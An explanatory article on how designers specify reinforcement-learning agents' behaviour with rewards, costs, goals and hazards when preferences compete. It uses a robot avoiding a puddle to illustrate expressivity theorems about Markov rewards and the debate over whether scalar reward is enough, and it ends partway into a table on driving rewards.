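# Specifying an agent's behaviour with and without rewards when preferences compete

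## What a designer specifies: rewards, costs, goals and hazards

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, learns how to behave from the outcomes of its actions. The designer usually specifies good behaviour with a reward, a number the agent receives after each step, and training pushes the agent towards behaviour with the largest expected total reward. Many tasks involve competing preferences, such as arriving quickly and staying out of danger. A designer can combine them all into one reward, keep some separate as costs, rank them by importance, or give the agent goals and hazards directly, without a reward.

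### A robot and a spill

A robot must cross a tiled room from the door to its charging dock, and there is a puddle on the direct path. The robot's *state* is the tile it stands on, and its *actions* are moves to neighbouring tiles. A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each state. The choice can be random, as when the robot tosses a coin at the door to pick a route. One crossing is an *episode*. In the standard mathematical model, the Markov decision process, the probabilities of what happens next depend only on the current state and action.

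The designer writes a *reward function*, which gives one number for each step. Suppose every move earns −1 and the move that reaches the dock earns an extra 20. This is a *Markov reward* because it depends only on the current state and action. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over the episode. The direct route takes four moves, two of which end on wet tiles, for a return of 20 − 4 = 16. The detour takes eight moves on dry floor, for a return of 12. An agent that maximises expected return will drive through the water, because wet and dry tiles earn the same reward.

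Most formulations also *discount* later rewards by multiplying a reward that comes *t* steps after the first by γᵗ, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, the two returns become about 11.1 and 3.9. The detour now compares much worse than before, although the designer has not changed any rewards. The discount is therefore part of what the designer specifies, even when chosen for mathematical convenience.

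To account for the water separately from the reward, the designer can add a *cost function*, which assigns a second number to each step. Here it is 1 for a move that ends on a wet tile and 0 for any other move. The direct route has a total cost of 2 and the detour 0. A *budget* is the largest expected total cost the designer allows a policy.

### Expected return as a weighted total of visits

A tally of where the robot goes is enough to work out all these totals. The table gives the undiscounted tally for the two routes and for a policy that takes the direct route one time in four.

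| Policy | Moves ending on dry floor | Moves ending on wet floor | Moves ending at the dock | Expected return | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct route | 1 | 2 | 1 | 16 | 2 |
| Detour | 7 | 0 | 1 | 12 | 0 |
| Direct route one time in four | 5.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 13 | 0.5 |

A move to dry or wet floor earns −1 and the move to the dock earns 19. In the last row the return is −5.5 − 0.5 + 19 = 13. The expected cost uses the same tally of moves, but weights wet moves by 1 and all others by 0.

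The entries are *visitation frequencies*, here grouped by kind of move. The full list has one entry for every pair of state and action. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, use the technical name, occupancy measure, and define the entry for state *s* and action *a* under policy π as

η(s, a) = Σₜ γᵗ · P(the agent is in s and takes a at step t).

The expected return is the sum over time of γᵗ times the expected reward at step *t*. That expected reward is itself a sum over states and actions of probability times reward. Swapping the order of the two sums gives

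expected return = Σ η(s, a) · R(s, a), summed over all states and actions.

The first factor depends on the policy and the environment, and the designer chooses the second. If the designer lowers the reward for a wet move from −1 to −4, the direct route's return falls to 10 and the detour's stays at 12, so the detour now has the higher return. The designer can calculate this without driving the robot again because the tally for each route hasn't changed.

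The formula also limits what a reward can do. The mixed policy's frequencies lie a quarter of the way from the detour's to the direct route's, so its return does too, whatever the reward. No Markov reward can therefore place the mixture strictly above both routes, so a designer who wants exactly that mixture, perhaps to spread wear across the floor, cannot get it by making it the only optimal policy. Karwowski and colleagues state more generally that the achievable frequencies form a convex shape with flat sides, that its corners all belong to deterministic policies, and that at least one deterministic policy is always optimal.

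Frequencies also determine the policy. The probability that the policy takes an action in a state is the frequency of that action in that state divided by the total for the state. *Compositional Planning for Logically Constrained Multi-Agent Markov Decision Processes* (2024) sets this out for episodes of fixed length, with separate entries for each time step. An algorithm can therefore search for good frequencies first and then calculate the policy from them. Some objectives on frequencies are not weighted totals. In imitation, for example, the aim is to bring the agent's frequencies as close as possible to an expert's (*Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning*, 2026).

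### Reach-avoid tasks

The robot's errand is a *reach-avoid task*, in which the agent must reach a goal without entering *hazard regions*, sets of states that the designer wants it to avoid. Li and Zitnik's (2025) examples in *Hindsight Relabeling is All You Need for Reach-Avoid Learning* include robot arms that reach past fragile objects and cell reprogramming, in which a series of genetic changes should turn one type of cell into another without passing through states that risk tumours.

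Control theory has a strict version of the task. *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2021) defines the reach-avoid set as the states from which some choice of controls brings the system to the target without first entering a failure set. Where chance affects the outcome, *Physics-informed Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Reach-Avoid Analysis* (2026) uses the maximum probability of reaching the target before the hazard and within a time limit. Success is then a single event, so a single reward can represent it. For example, if the episode ends at the first wet tile and the only reward is 1 for reaching the dock, the undiscounted expected return equals the probability of success. Li and Zitnik use a looser version with two separate scores, one for ending at the goal and one for the share of steps inside a hazard.

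Staying dry conflicts with arriving quickly when a puddle is on the short route, because avoiding it takes longer, but not when the puddle is in a far corner. In preliminary work, Li and Zitnik noticed that a policy could rush straight through a hazard and still have a low total cost because the trip was so short.

A time limit can turn that delay into failure. If the robot has only six moves, it can't reach the dock by the eight-move detour. Li and Zitnik gave a simulated robot arm 50 steps to reach a point while avoiding a box, and tested the effect of adding expert demonstrations to the training data. The agent got better at avoiding large boxes but reached the goal less often. With the largest box, it reached the goal in every episode without the demonstrations, and in 79% of episodes when they made up 30% of the data. Li and Zitnik think this is probably because the experts swung wide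 of the box, which used up the time.

Sometimes no route avoids the hazard, as when the puddle stretches from wall to wall. In a simulation of gene activity in the developing mouse heart, Li and Zitnik named the cell's starting state as the hazard. The agent could not avoid a state it was already in, but it left after three steps, compared with five when they named no hazard. Under the strict definition, every policy here has a success probability of zero, so they all rank equally. A designer who prefers three steps to five needs a measure of how much contact the agent has with the hazard.

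Which aim should give way depends on the hazard. Li and Zitnik give the example of a vehicle that must never hit pedestrians but may drive through a construction zone if it has to.

### The reward hypothesis and a practical complaint

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, separate deciding what the task is from choosing a signal that leads the agent to do it. In their thought experiment, a designer, Alice, has a task in mind and writes a reward function for a learning agent, Bob. Deciding on the task takes more than naming a goal. On a small grid with a goal square and a fire square, the instruction to reach the goal as fast as possible identifies the best behaviour, but it does not distinguish between walking into the fire and standing at the start for ever, a distinction most designers would make.

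The computer scientist Richard Sutton's well-known reward hypothesis is that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" can be well understood as maximising the expected "cumulative sum of a received scalar signal", the reward. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, date the hypothesis to 2004 and prove that a version of it holds exactly when the preferences meet certain conditions. Abel and colleagues and *The Reward Hypothesis is False* prove that there are tasks no Markov reward can express.

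The complaint in the reach-avoid literature is more practical. Li and Zitnik write that reward-based formulations "often struggle to represent multiple behavioral preferences simultaneously", especially when reaching a goal conflicts with avoiding hazards. They accept that a reward with several components could in theory represent both aims, but they argue that such rewards are hard to balance, relying on earlier work on reward design. This is compatible with Sutton's hypothesis, since a suitable reward may exist even if the designer fails to find it.

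For example, suppose the designer subtracts an extra 15 for each wet move, and the robot has ten moves and also gets −1 for each move it spends waiting. The robot now goes round a small puddle, as intended. If the puddle spans the room, crossing returns 16 − 30 = −14 and waiting at the door returns −10, so the robot never sets out. Any penalty between 2 and 13 would have sent it round the small puddle and across the large one, but a designer who had seen only the small puddle had no reason to keep the penalty below 13.

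*Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2026) raises the separate objection that penalties and constraints usually measure risk through accumulated totals, which do not directly encode the probability of reaching the goal safely. For example, an expected cost of 0.5 can mean two wet moves in a quarter of the crossings, which leaves three quarters dry, or one wet move in half of them, which leaves only half dry. Better balancing of the reward against the cost does not help, because the expected cost is the same in both cases.

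### Three meanings of "reward-free"

Several groups of researchers describe their methods as "reward-free", and each group removes a different thing.

Methods that give the agent its goals as inputs do not need a hand-written reward or cost function. Li and Zitnik start from recordings of an agent that moved at random. In a step called *hindsight relabelling*, they treat the state in which a recording ended as if it had been the goal, and they label regions that the agent happened to enter or miss as hazards. The agent then learns, without a reward, to predict the recorded actions from the goal and the hazards. The designer still has to specify which states a hazard covers, because the labels depend on it.

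The name "reward-free" is open to dispute. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues, 2025) classes goal-conditioned learning among the methods that take a reward as input, because each goal defines its own task. Under this scheme, no goal-conditioned method can be reward-free. The classification fits the many goal-conditioned algorithms that learn from a reward for reaching the goal, but it fits Li and Zitnik's less well, because theirs learns by prediction from labelled recordings.

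Other researchers leave the reward for the designer's task out of the first stage of training and add it later. In *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (2020), the agent first explores and stores what it observes. The designer can then choose any number of reward functions, one after another, and compute a good policy for each without collecting more data. During exploration, the algorithm still generates artificial rewards, such as 1 for being in a given state at a given step and 0 otherwise, to make the agent visit every state it can.

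The order can be reversed in this way because expected return is calculated by multiplying a policy's visitation frequencies by the reward, so an agent can learn the frequencies of many policies before it has a reward. Di Ventura and colleagues describe *zero-shot* methods that work this way and need no further training once they have a reward. The designer must still supply that reward, or some other objective such as a set of frequencies to match. *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) points out that current methods require the reward as a ready-made collection of states with their rewards, which a designer cannot provide when the reward is a user's live reaction.

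Developers often train language models on human comparisons between pairs of answers. The older method first uses the comparisons to train a reward model, a network that scores answers, and then trains the language model to earn high scores. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024) and *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* (2025) use "reward-free" only for methods that skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the comparisons. The best known is direct preference optimisation (DPO). *A Survey on Progress in LLM Alignment* (2025) explains that DPO still contains a reward. DPO divides the probability that the model in training gives to an answer by the probability that a fixed reference model gives to it, and treats the logarithm of the result as the answer's reward.

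## Check whether one reward can express what is wanted

Before choosing reward numbers, the designer can write down which policies are better than others and check whether any reward puts them in that order. The numbers mean little apart from the order they produce. Doubling every reward, for example, doubles every return but leaves the order unchanged. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) compares a reward to the form of a sentence and the preference over policies to its meaning. Some preferences cannot be expressed by any reward, and a designer who finds this out early can stop tuning numbers that will never produce the right order.

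### Four routes and five ways to rank them

Suppose the floor is slippery and the robot has a time limit, so any route to the dock may fail and may end in the puddle. The designer has measured four policies.

| Policy | Chance of reaching the dock | Chance of entering the puddle |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 95% | 40% |
| Middle | 60% | 20% |
| Detour | 40% | 2% |
| Stay at the door | 0% | 0% |

Both columns are expected totals that a reward can produce. Without discounting, a reward of 1 for reaching the dock gives the first column, and a penalty of 1 for entering the puddle gives the second, as long as the robot never enters it twice.

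The designer still needs a rule for combining the two. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2023) study rules that rank all policies by combining several expected returns. The next table shows the weighted sum and their four other examples, each with a version for the robot.

| Rule | How it compares two policies | Version for the robot | Order, best first |
|---|---|---|---|
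| Weighted sum | Multiply each return by a fixed weight and add | Chance of dock minus chance of puddle | Direct, middle, detour, stay |
| Ranking (LexMax) | The first return decides, and later ones only break ties | Least puddle, then most dock | Stay, detour, middle, direct |
| Worst aim (MaxMin) | Compare each policy's lowest return | Lower of the chance of docking and the chance of staying dry | Direct and middle tied, detour, stay |
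| Thresholds met (MaxSat) | Count the returns that reach their thresholds | Dock at least 50%, puddle at most 30% | Middle, then the other three tied |
| Threshold, then maximise (ConSat) | Policies that meet a threshold on the first return come first, in order of the second; the rest follow, in order of the first | Puddle at most 20%, then most dock | Middle, detour, stay, direct |

A designer could defend any of these, and the measurements do not settle which is right.

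### Only weighted sums reduce to one reward

Skalse and Abate set a demanding standard. A reward expresses a rule only if it puts all policies in the rule's order, including the bad ones and the random ones. They prove that if any Markov reward does this, then so does a reward of the form

R(s, a) = w₁R₁(s, a) + … + wₖRₖ(s, a),

where R₁ to Rₖ are the original rewards and the weights are fixed numbers. If no weights give the designer's order, then, a cleverer reward on the same states and actions will not give it either.

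The proof uses visitation frequencies. Suppose some reward R reproduces the rule's order. The rule depends only on the k expected returns, so it ranks two policies equally when they agree on all k, and R must give them equal returns too. If a policy's frequencies lie in the interior of the achievable region, any small enough shift produces the frequencies of another policy. When the shift leaves all k returns unchanged, the return under R must also stay the same. Because returns are linear in the frequencies, R's return is constant in every such direction and must therefore be a weighted sum of the k returns. In the robot's case, R cannot also reward keeping close to the wall, because it would then give different returns to policies that the designer's rule ranks equally.

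Skalse and Abate's result resembles a theorem from economics. John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that if a group is indifferent whenever all its members are, and the group and its members all maximise expected utility, then the group's utility is a weighted sum of the members' utilities. In Skalse and Abate's version, aims take the place of the members. They needed a new proof because Harsanyi assumed finitely many outcomes and preferences over every possible lottery, whereas an agent can have infinitely many trajectories and its policies can produce only some of the lotteries over them.

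So no single reward can express the other four rules in the table, except when a rule reduces to something simpler.

One reward cannot express LexMax if at least two of the rewards it ranks really differ, meaning that neither gives all policies the same return and they order the policies neither identically nor in exact reverse. For example, a policy that takes the direct route just under half the time and otherwise stays at the door enters the puddle 19.99% of the time and docks about 47% of the time. LexMax ranks this policy above the middle route because it enters the puddle 0.01 percentage points less often. A weighted sum gives the same order only if the weight on the puddle is above 1,250. A pair of policies with closer puddle rates needs a larger weight, so no weight is large enough for all pairs.

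A single Markov reward cannot express MaxMin, which ranks policies by their lowest return across several rewards, unless the same reward has the lowest return under every policy. In that case, only that reward matters. For example, suppose a robot scores 60% on its worst aim if it takes the direct route and 40% if it takes the detour. If it takes the direct route 62% of the time and the detour otherwise, it scores 74% on both aims. MaxMin therefore prefers the mixture to either route, but no Markov reward can rank a mixture above both of its parts.

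MaxSat ranks policies by how many thresholds they reach. No single reward can express this ranking if one policy reaches a threshold that another misses. As one policy gradually changes into the other, its expected return changes smoothly but the number of thresholds it reaches changes in jumps, so the two measures cannot rank all policies the same way.

A single reward cannot express ConSat unless its two rewards already order policies identically, every policy meets the threshold, or no policy exceeds it. The robot's puddle threshold is in the middle of the range, so none of these exceptions applies.

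These results also matter for learned rewards. Skalse and Abate point out that most methods for learning a reward from human data look for a single Markov reward, so they assume that the human's preferences have this form. Skalse and Abate leave open how much a designer loses by approximating another rule with a single reward.

### What a weight can pick out

Let the robot's reward be the chance of docking minus *w* times the chance of entering the puddle. The four scores are 0.95 − 0.40*w* for the direct route, 0.60 − 0.20*w* for the middle, 0.40 − 0.02*w* for the detour and 0 for staying at the door. The direct route has the highest score up to *w* = 0.55/0.38, or about 1.45. The detour is best from there to *w* = 20, and staying is best above 20.

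No value of *w* makes the middle route score highest, because it scores above the direct route only if *w* is more than 1.75 and above the detour only if *w* is less than 1.11.

Whether this is a loss depends on whether the robot may choose its route at random. A robot that takes the direct route 47% of the time and the detour otherwise enters the puddle 20% of the time, as often as on the middle route, but reaches the dock 66% of the time instead of 60%. A designer who is happy with that doesn't need the middle route. If the designer must paint one fixed path on the floor, the middle route may well be the best compromise, but no weight will make the robot choose it.

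The coin-tossing policy is also the best one under a puddle budget of 20%, and here the weight fails in a different way. It can make this 47% mixture one of the best policies but never the only one. At *w* ≈ 1.45 the direct route, the detour and all their mixtures tie at a score of 0.37. At a slightly lower weight the best policy always goes direct, and at a slightly higher weight it always takes the detour. An agent trained at exactly the tying weight may enter the puddle anywhere from 2% to 40% of the time and still be optimal, which is why algorithms for budgets track the budgeted quantity separately.

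### Acceptable behaviour, and a program that tests for a reward

A designer may not want to rank every policy. Abel and colleagues consider three definitions of a task. The first is a set of acceptable policies, with all others unacceptable. The second is a partial order of policies, in which the designer calls some excellent, some good and some terrible and has no view on the rest. The third is a partial order of trajectories of a fixed length, which allows instructions such as reaching the goal safely within thirty steps or, failing that, a halfway point within twenty. For each definition, they prove that some environment has a task that no Markov reward can express.

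Their main counterexample needs only two states and two actions. A robot alternates between two rooms whatever it does, and in each room it either cleans or recharges. The designer wants it to clean in one room and recharge in the other, and does not mind which room is used for which. Because the robot's actions do not affect which room comes next, its return is a part earned in the first room plus a part earned in the second. The returns of the two acceptable policies add up to four parts, one for cleaning and one for recharging in each room. The returns of the two unacceptable policies, always cleaning and always recharging, add up to the same total, so the acceptable policies cannot both have higher returns than the unacceptable ones. "Always move in the same direction" fails on a grid for a similar reason, because any reward that makes all four directions optimal also makes it optimal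 to switch between them.

Whether one reward is enough can depend on whether the designer needs all acceptable policies to tie. Suppose the only unacceptable policy is to recharge in both rooms. Any reward that makes the other three policies tie for first place makes the fourth tie with them. But a reward that is higher for cleaning than for recharging ranks all three above the fourth, though not equally, which may be good enough.

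Abel and colleagues also give an efficient test for whether a Markov reward can express a task. The designer supplies the environment and the acceptable policies. A program calculates the visitation frequencies of each acceptable policy and of its neighbours, which are the unacceptable policies that differ from it in a single state. The test looks for rewards, one for each state-action pair, that give all acceptable policies equal returns and every neighbour a return lower by at least a margin ε. A policy's return is the sum of these rewards weighted by its visitation frequencies, so the requirements are linear in the rewards, and a linear-programming solver can find the rewards with the largest ε. If ε is above zero, these rewards express the task; otherwise, no Markov reward does.

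The neighbours are enough because one can always improve a suboptimal policy by changing its action in one state at a time until it is optimal. Any such path from an unacceptable policy to an acceptable one must pass through a neighbour. Returns rise along the path, so if the neighbours score below the acceptable policies, everything further out does too. With four states and three actions, for example, there are 81 deterministic policies, but a single acceptable policy has only eight neighbours. The method only works if rewards can be any number. If they must come from a short fixed list, the problem becomes NP-hard, so an efficient method for all cases is unlikely to exist.

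To find out how common it is for no reward to express a task, Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting they tried, usually one with four states and three actions. They varied six properties, including the discount, the number of acceptable policies and the randomness of the environment. In nearly every setting, no reward could express some of the sets. The share that a reward could express fell as the acceptable policies became less alike, which fits the two-room example, where the acceptable policies have nothing in common. But designers do not choose tasks at random, so these shares are a poor guide to how often a real specification will fail.

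Abel and colleagues also used a reward from the program to train an agent on the small grid with a goal and a fire. The agent slipped sideways on 35% of its moves. They accepted only two policies. Under both, an agent next to the fire never aims past it, but chooses a safe direction and waits for a slip to carry it onwards. With the program's reward, a standard learning algorithm soon found one of these policies. With the usual reward of 1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, it settled on slightly different behaviour, because that reward makes other policies optimal. The difference over 50 runs was small, but it affected how the agent behaved near the fire, where the designer had specific requirements.

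### When a second reward helps

The two-room task becomes expressible with two rewards, each with its own threshold. Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, counts a policy as acceptable if its return under each reward reaches that reward's threshold. Suppose recharging earns 1 under the first reward and −1 under the second, and cleaning earns 0 under both. With a discount of 0.9, the total on the first reward is 0 for always cleaning, 10 for always recharging, and about 4.7 and 5.3 for the two acceptable policies. Thresholds of 2 on the first reward and −8 on the second admit only policies whose total on the first reward is between 2 and 8.

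Miura gives exact conditions for when rewards can separate acceptable from unacceptable policies. One reward with one threshold is enough if and only if no mixture of acceptable policies has the same visitation frequencies as a mixture of unacceptable ones. If the designer may use several rewards, it is enough that no single unacceptable policy has the same frequencies as a mixture of acceptable ones. Deterministic policies always meet this weaker condition unless an acceptable and an unacceptable policy behave identically in practice, because their frequencies are at the corners of the achievable region. The designer never needs more rewards than there are unacceptable policies.

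The four routes show the same contrast if the rewards may depend only on the dock and the puddle. Some mixture of going direct, taking the detour and staying at the door has exactly the middle route's two percentages, so no single threshold on a weighted sum can admit the middle route and exclude the other three. The two thresholds in the MaxSat row of the table make that separation. Miura's result covers only which policies are acceptable, so a designer who wants the best of them also needs something to maximise.

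### One reward for several environments

Designers usually hope to reuse a reward. Suppose a designer wants the agent to choose between the direct route and the detour without randomising. Of the routes on which it enters the puddle at most 20% of the time, it should take the one on which it docks more often. On the slippery floor, that is the detour, and the reward favours the detour only if the weight is above 1.45. On a dry day, the agent might dock 97% of the time and enter the puddle 18% of the time on the direct route, compared with 90% and 1% on the detour. It should then take the direct route, which the reward favours only if the weight is below 0.41. So although some weights work for each day, no single weight works for both.

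Abel and colleagues prove that there may be no single reward that expresses the same acceptable policies in every environment, even if a suitable reward exists for each environment alone. The problem is not limited to weights, since it can arise even when the designer can set a separate reward for every state and action. Their program can search for a common reward if the designer has a finite list of environments, but it cannot help a designer who does not know where the agent will work.

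Some preferences inherently depend on the environment. Skalse and Abate's example is the instruction that the agent should always be able to return to its starting point, whether or not it ever does. In a known building, the designer can list the rooms from which there is no return and penalise entering them, but another building would need a different list. Skalse and Abate prove that every preference of this sort can be expressed by a reward in any single environment, but that no single reward works in all environments, except in degenerate cases where what is possible makes no difference. They consider such preferences useful for safety. If the training simulation understated the risks, an agent that avoids any state from which it could quickly reach danger has some protection that an agent avoiding only the danger itself lacks.

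### Paying for the route

For any deterministic policy, there is a reward that makes it optimal, which may be enough if the designer only needs the best policy. Skalse and Abate's appendix constructs such a reward by assigning 0 to the prescribed action in each state and −1 to any other action. This makes the middle route optimal, although no weight on the puddle does. It doesn't contradict the theorem, because the new reward is assigned to particular moves on particular tiles, regardless of docks and puddles.

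The designer must work out the middle route before writing this reward, which leaves the agent little to do. The reward also specifies only the route and does not include the preference that made it a good one. If someone mops up the puddle, the robot still takes the middle route. A robot that steps off the path to avoid the water loses as much reward as one that steps off into the water.

Skalse and Abate have another reason for caring about the whole order. In a complex task, training seldom finds the optimal policy, so the reward must also correctly rank the imperfect policies that training does find. This argument is persuasive for a walking robot or a large neural network, but less so for a small planning problem that a computer can solve exactly. In such a problem, some rules that failed the stronger standard meet the weaker one. For example, under the ranking that puts the puddle first,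 staying at the door is the best of the four routes, and it is also the best under any weight above 20.

A budget and the worst-aim rule both fail even the weaker standard when the best policy is a mixture, because a mixture is never the only optimal policy for a single reward. Skalse and Abate give the example of playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability.

### Adding memory to the state

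Another reply is that Markov rewards look weak only because the state leaves things out. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (2019) gives the example of a robot that should earn a reward for bringing coffee only if someone asked for it earlier and has not yet had it. No Markov reward can express this if the state shows only what is happening now, but an ordinary one can if the state also records outstanding requests. A *reward machine* adds this kind of memory systematically. It is a small automaton that changes state as relevant events occur, and *Neural Reward Machines* (2024) explains that the environment's state and the automaton's state together are enough to make the reward Markov.

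The reply is right about the two-room task. If the robot remembers what it did in the last room, the designer can reward it for doing the other thing in the next. Abel and colleagues accept that rewards can depend on history, but they warn that learning becomes hard because the number of possible histories grows rapidly with their length. A short memory avoids this if it holds the right information, but someone has to decide what that is.

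Memory does not help a reward express the puddle budget, because the budget limits how often the robot enters the puddle on average, and even a complete record of a single crossing does not contain that average. Bowling and colleagues give the axioms that explain why memory helps in the other case but not in this one.

### The axioms behind the reward hypothesis

Bowling and colleagues start from preferences between lotteries over histories. A history is a finite sequence of observations and actions, and a lottery gives each history a probability. A policy in an environment produces such a lottery. They assume these preferences satisfy four axioms on which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern based utility theory, and add a fifth of their own.

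*Completeness* requires the designer to prefer one of any two lotteries or be indifferent between them. *Transitivity* rules out cycles, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. *Independence* requires that if A is at least as good as B, it remains so when both are mixed with the same third lottery in the same proportion. *Continuity* requires that if B lies between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

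Under the new axiom, *temporal γ-indifference*, putting the same step before two different continuations may shrink the difference in value between them by that step's discount factor γ, but it cannot reverse their order. The factor can vary from step to step.

Preferences that satisfy the first four axioms have a utility function on histories, and the better lottery is the one with the higher expected utility. The designer can turn this into a reward by paying, at each step, the increase in utility that the step brings. Such a reward may depend on everything that has happened so far. The fifth axiom removes this dependence, and the utility of a step *t* followed by a history *h* becomes

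u(t, h) = r(t) + γ(t) · u(h).

Bowling and colleagues prove that a Markov reward with step-dependent discounts exists if and only if all five axioms hold. If a preference violates only the fifth axiom, the designer can fix this by adding information to the state. If it violates any of the first four, the designer cannot express it as an expected sum of rewards, even if the state records the entire past.

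The two-room task violates the fifth axiom. The designer prefers that the agent recharge in the second room if it cleaned in the first, and that it clean in the second room if it recharged in the first.

A budget violates independence. With a puddle budget of 20%, the detour is better than the direct route, which is over budget. Suppose the robot instead stays at the door half the time in both cases. The direct mixture then enters the puddle 20% of the time, just within budget, and docks 47.5% of the time. The detour mixture docks only 20% of the time, so the direct mixture is now preferred. Bowling and colleagues construct a similar reversal from four short histories.

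Preferences under the same budget also violate continuity. The middle route is better than staying at the door, and staying is better than the direct route, so continuity requires some mixture of the middle and direct routes to be exactly as good as staying. No such mixture exists. The middle route uses the whole budget, so mixing in any amount of the direct route exceeds it and makes the result worse than staying.

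A risk-averse designer might prefer a certain return of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing. Economists model this preference by applying a concave utility function, such as a logarithm, to the return and maximising the expected result. Skalse and Abate prove that, for discounts of at least 0.5, no Markov reward can reproduce any of the standard functions of this kind over all possible trajectories. Another Markov reward that ranks trajectories in the same order can only rescale the return and add a constant. Including the running total in the state helps, because the reward can then be the change in utility at each step.

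Bowling and colleagues discuss a penalty on the variance of the return. In their example, chance gives the agent 0 or 1, and the agent then chooses 0 or 1 for itself. With a large penalty, it should choose the opposite of what it got, so that the total is always 1. They attribute the difficulty to the fifth axiom and propose a richer state, which does allow a reward for this behaviour. But a variance penalty can also violate independence. Suppose the designer scores a lottery by its mean minus three times its variance, so that a certain 1 beats a certain 0. If each is instead given a 50% chance of being replaced by 0, the first has mean 0.5 and variance 0.25 and scores −0.25, while the second still scores 0, so the preference reverses. Adding a memory of the episode to the state does not prevent this reversal.

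| Preference | Axiom it violates | Can memory in the state repair it? |
|---|---|---|
| Budget on the chance of entering the puddle | Independence and continuity | No |
| Strict ranking of aims | Continuity | No |
| Best worst aim | Independence | No |
| Most thresholds met | Independence | No |
| Different actions in the two rooms | Temporal γ-indifference | Yes |
| Concave utility of the total | Temporal γ-indifference | Yes |
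| Variance penalty | Independence, and in the example above temporal γ-indifference | Not in general |
| Aims the designer cannot compare | Completeness | No |

A defender of the reward hypothesis may say that the table lists faults in the preferences, and that a designer who reverses a preference because of a coin toss has not thought hard enough. Bowling and colleagues do say that budgets can fall outside what they mean by goals and purposes. This objection has some force for the robot. If a wet robot costs a known amount to dry, the designer should put that amount in the reward and drop the 20% limit. But some limits really do apply to averages, such as a permitted accident rate for a fleet of vehicles, and an operator cannot replace such a limit with a penalty per accident merely because the penalty would be more coherent.

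### The dispute over whether scalar reward is enough

In *Reward is Enough* (2021), Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton proposed that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. They wrote that a scalar reward, a single number at each time step, "can represent weighted combinations of objectives", different trade-offs over time and attitudes to risk. They regarded methods for several objectives as solutions to special cases.

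Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, reply that scalar reward is the special case, since a list of rewards can have length one. They point out that weighted sums cannot represent a strict ranking and miss some of the best compromises, such as the robot's middle route. Their point is strongest when the agent must use a single deterministic policy, because a mixture of policies, where allowed, does better on average than the middle route. The results above suggest that Silver and colleagues are right about risk only if the state includes enough memory, and only for some attitudes to risk.

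Vamplew and colleagues also appeal to biology. They doubt that a single reward signal lies behind animals' separate drives for food, water and safety from pain, because the importance of each drive changes with circumstances. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a fixed function can combine several drives into one number and the state can include the circumstances. Hamidi and Deacon (2026), who also criticise scalar reward, concede both points in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*. For example, a hungry animal and a full one are in different states, so the same reward function can value food differently in each.

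Hamidi and Deacon base their case against a single reward on the form of an animal's drives. Body temperature and blood chemistry have lethal limits, so they think an animal must meet minimum requirements rather than maximise quantities. They compare these requirements to a budget on risk, which violates independence. The comparison is doubtful because a lethal limit applies to the actual temperature of one animal, which a state can record and a reward can penalise, whereas the budgets that violate independence apply to averages over many possible lives. Their objection to completeness is better. They point out that grass and grasshoppers both survive, in different niches, and they see no single scale on which one is the better solution.

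Other arguments in the exchange are about convenience and safety more than about what a reward can express. Vamplew and colleagues observe that an agent which learns about each objective separately can adapt almost at once when their importance changes, while an agent that has only ever received the combined number has no basis for adapting. They also object to an example in *Reward is Enough*, in which an agent that earns 1 for every round pebble might learn to use tools, persuade people to help and found a company. They compare it to the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment in which a superintelligent machine uses up the world's resources to make paperclips. They expect designers to make fewer mistakes if they write safety as a separate objective, and they want people to be able to see and correct the trade-off. A scalar reward could still include safety, since pebbles minus a weighted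 count of harms is also one number. A list of rewards also does not choose a policy by itself, so Vamplew and colleagues leave that to a utility function, which an overseer can revise after reviewing what the agent did.

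## Use one reward: setting the weights and reading what they imply

A designer whose preferences fit a weighted sum still has to choose the weights. For a reach-avoid task, the reward usually has three parts: a bonus *G* for reaching the goal, a small penalty *c* for every step, and a penalty *P* for entering a hazard. Only the ratios of these values affect behaviour, so the designer can fix *G* at 1 and choose the other two. Choosing them is hard even when suitable weights exist, because the parts have no common unit, and few people can say how many seconds of delay are as bad as a collision. But the designer can work out what a set of weights implies before training the agent.

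### The risk that a penalty allows

Suppose an episode ends when the agent reaches the goal or enters the hazard, and leave out the step penalty for now. An agent that stays put gets 0. If it sets out and enters the hazard with probability *q*, its expected return is (1 − *q*)*G* − *qP*. Setting out is at least as good as staying put when

q ≤ G / (G + P).

The right-hand side is the *indifference point*, the hazard probability at which the two options score the same. If the penalty equals the bonus, the indifference point is 50%. If the penalty is ten times the bonus, it is 9.1%, so a designer who picks round numbers such as 1 and −10 has allowed a risk of one in eleven, perhaps without noticing. A penalty 99 times the bonus lowers the indifference point to 1%, and lowering it to one in 10,000 requires a penalty 9,999 times the bonus.

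### Crash rates implied by published driving rewards

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2023), in *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving*, did this calculation for rewards that researchers had used to train simulated cars. They surveyed 19 publications, most from leading robotics and machine-learning venues, and studied ten closely, writing to the authors for missing details. For each of the nine in which collisions were possible, they estimated the undiscounted return of three trips: one that succeeds, one that goes well until the car crashes halfway, and one in which the car never leaves its parking place.

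Seven of the nine rewards give a higher score to crashing halfway than to staying parked. One of the seven was for a racing game, which Knox and colleagues say nobody should judge by real-world standards. The table shows one of the other six, along with the two rewards that rank the trips correctly.

| Task | Success | Crash halfway | Parked | Crash risk at which driving and parking tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
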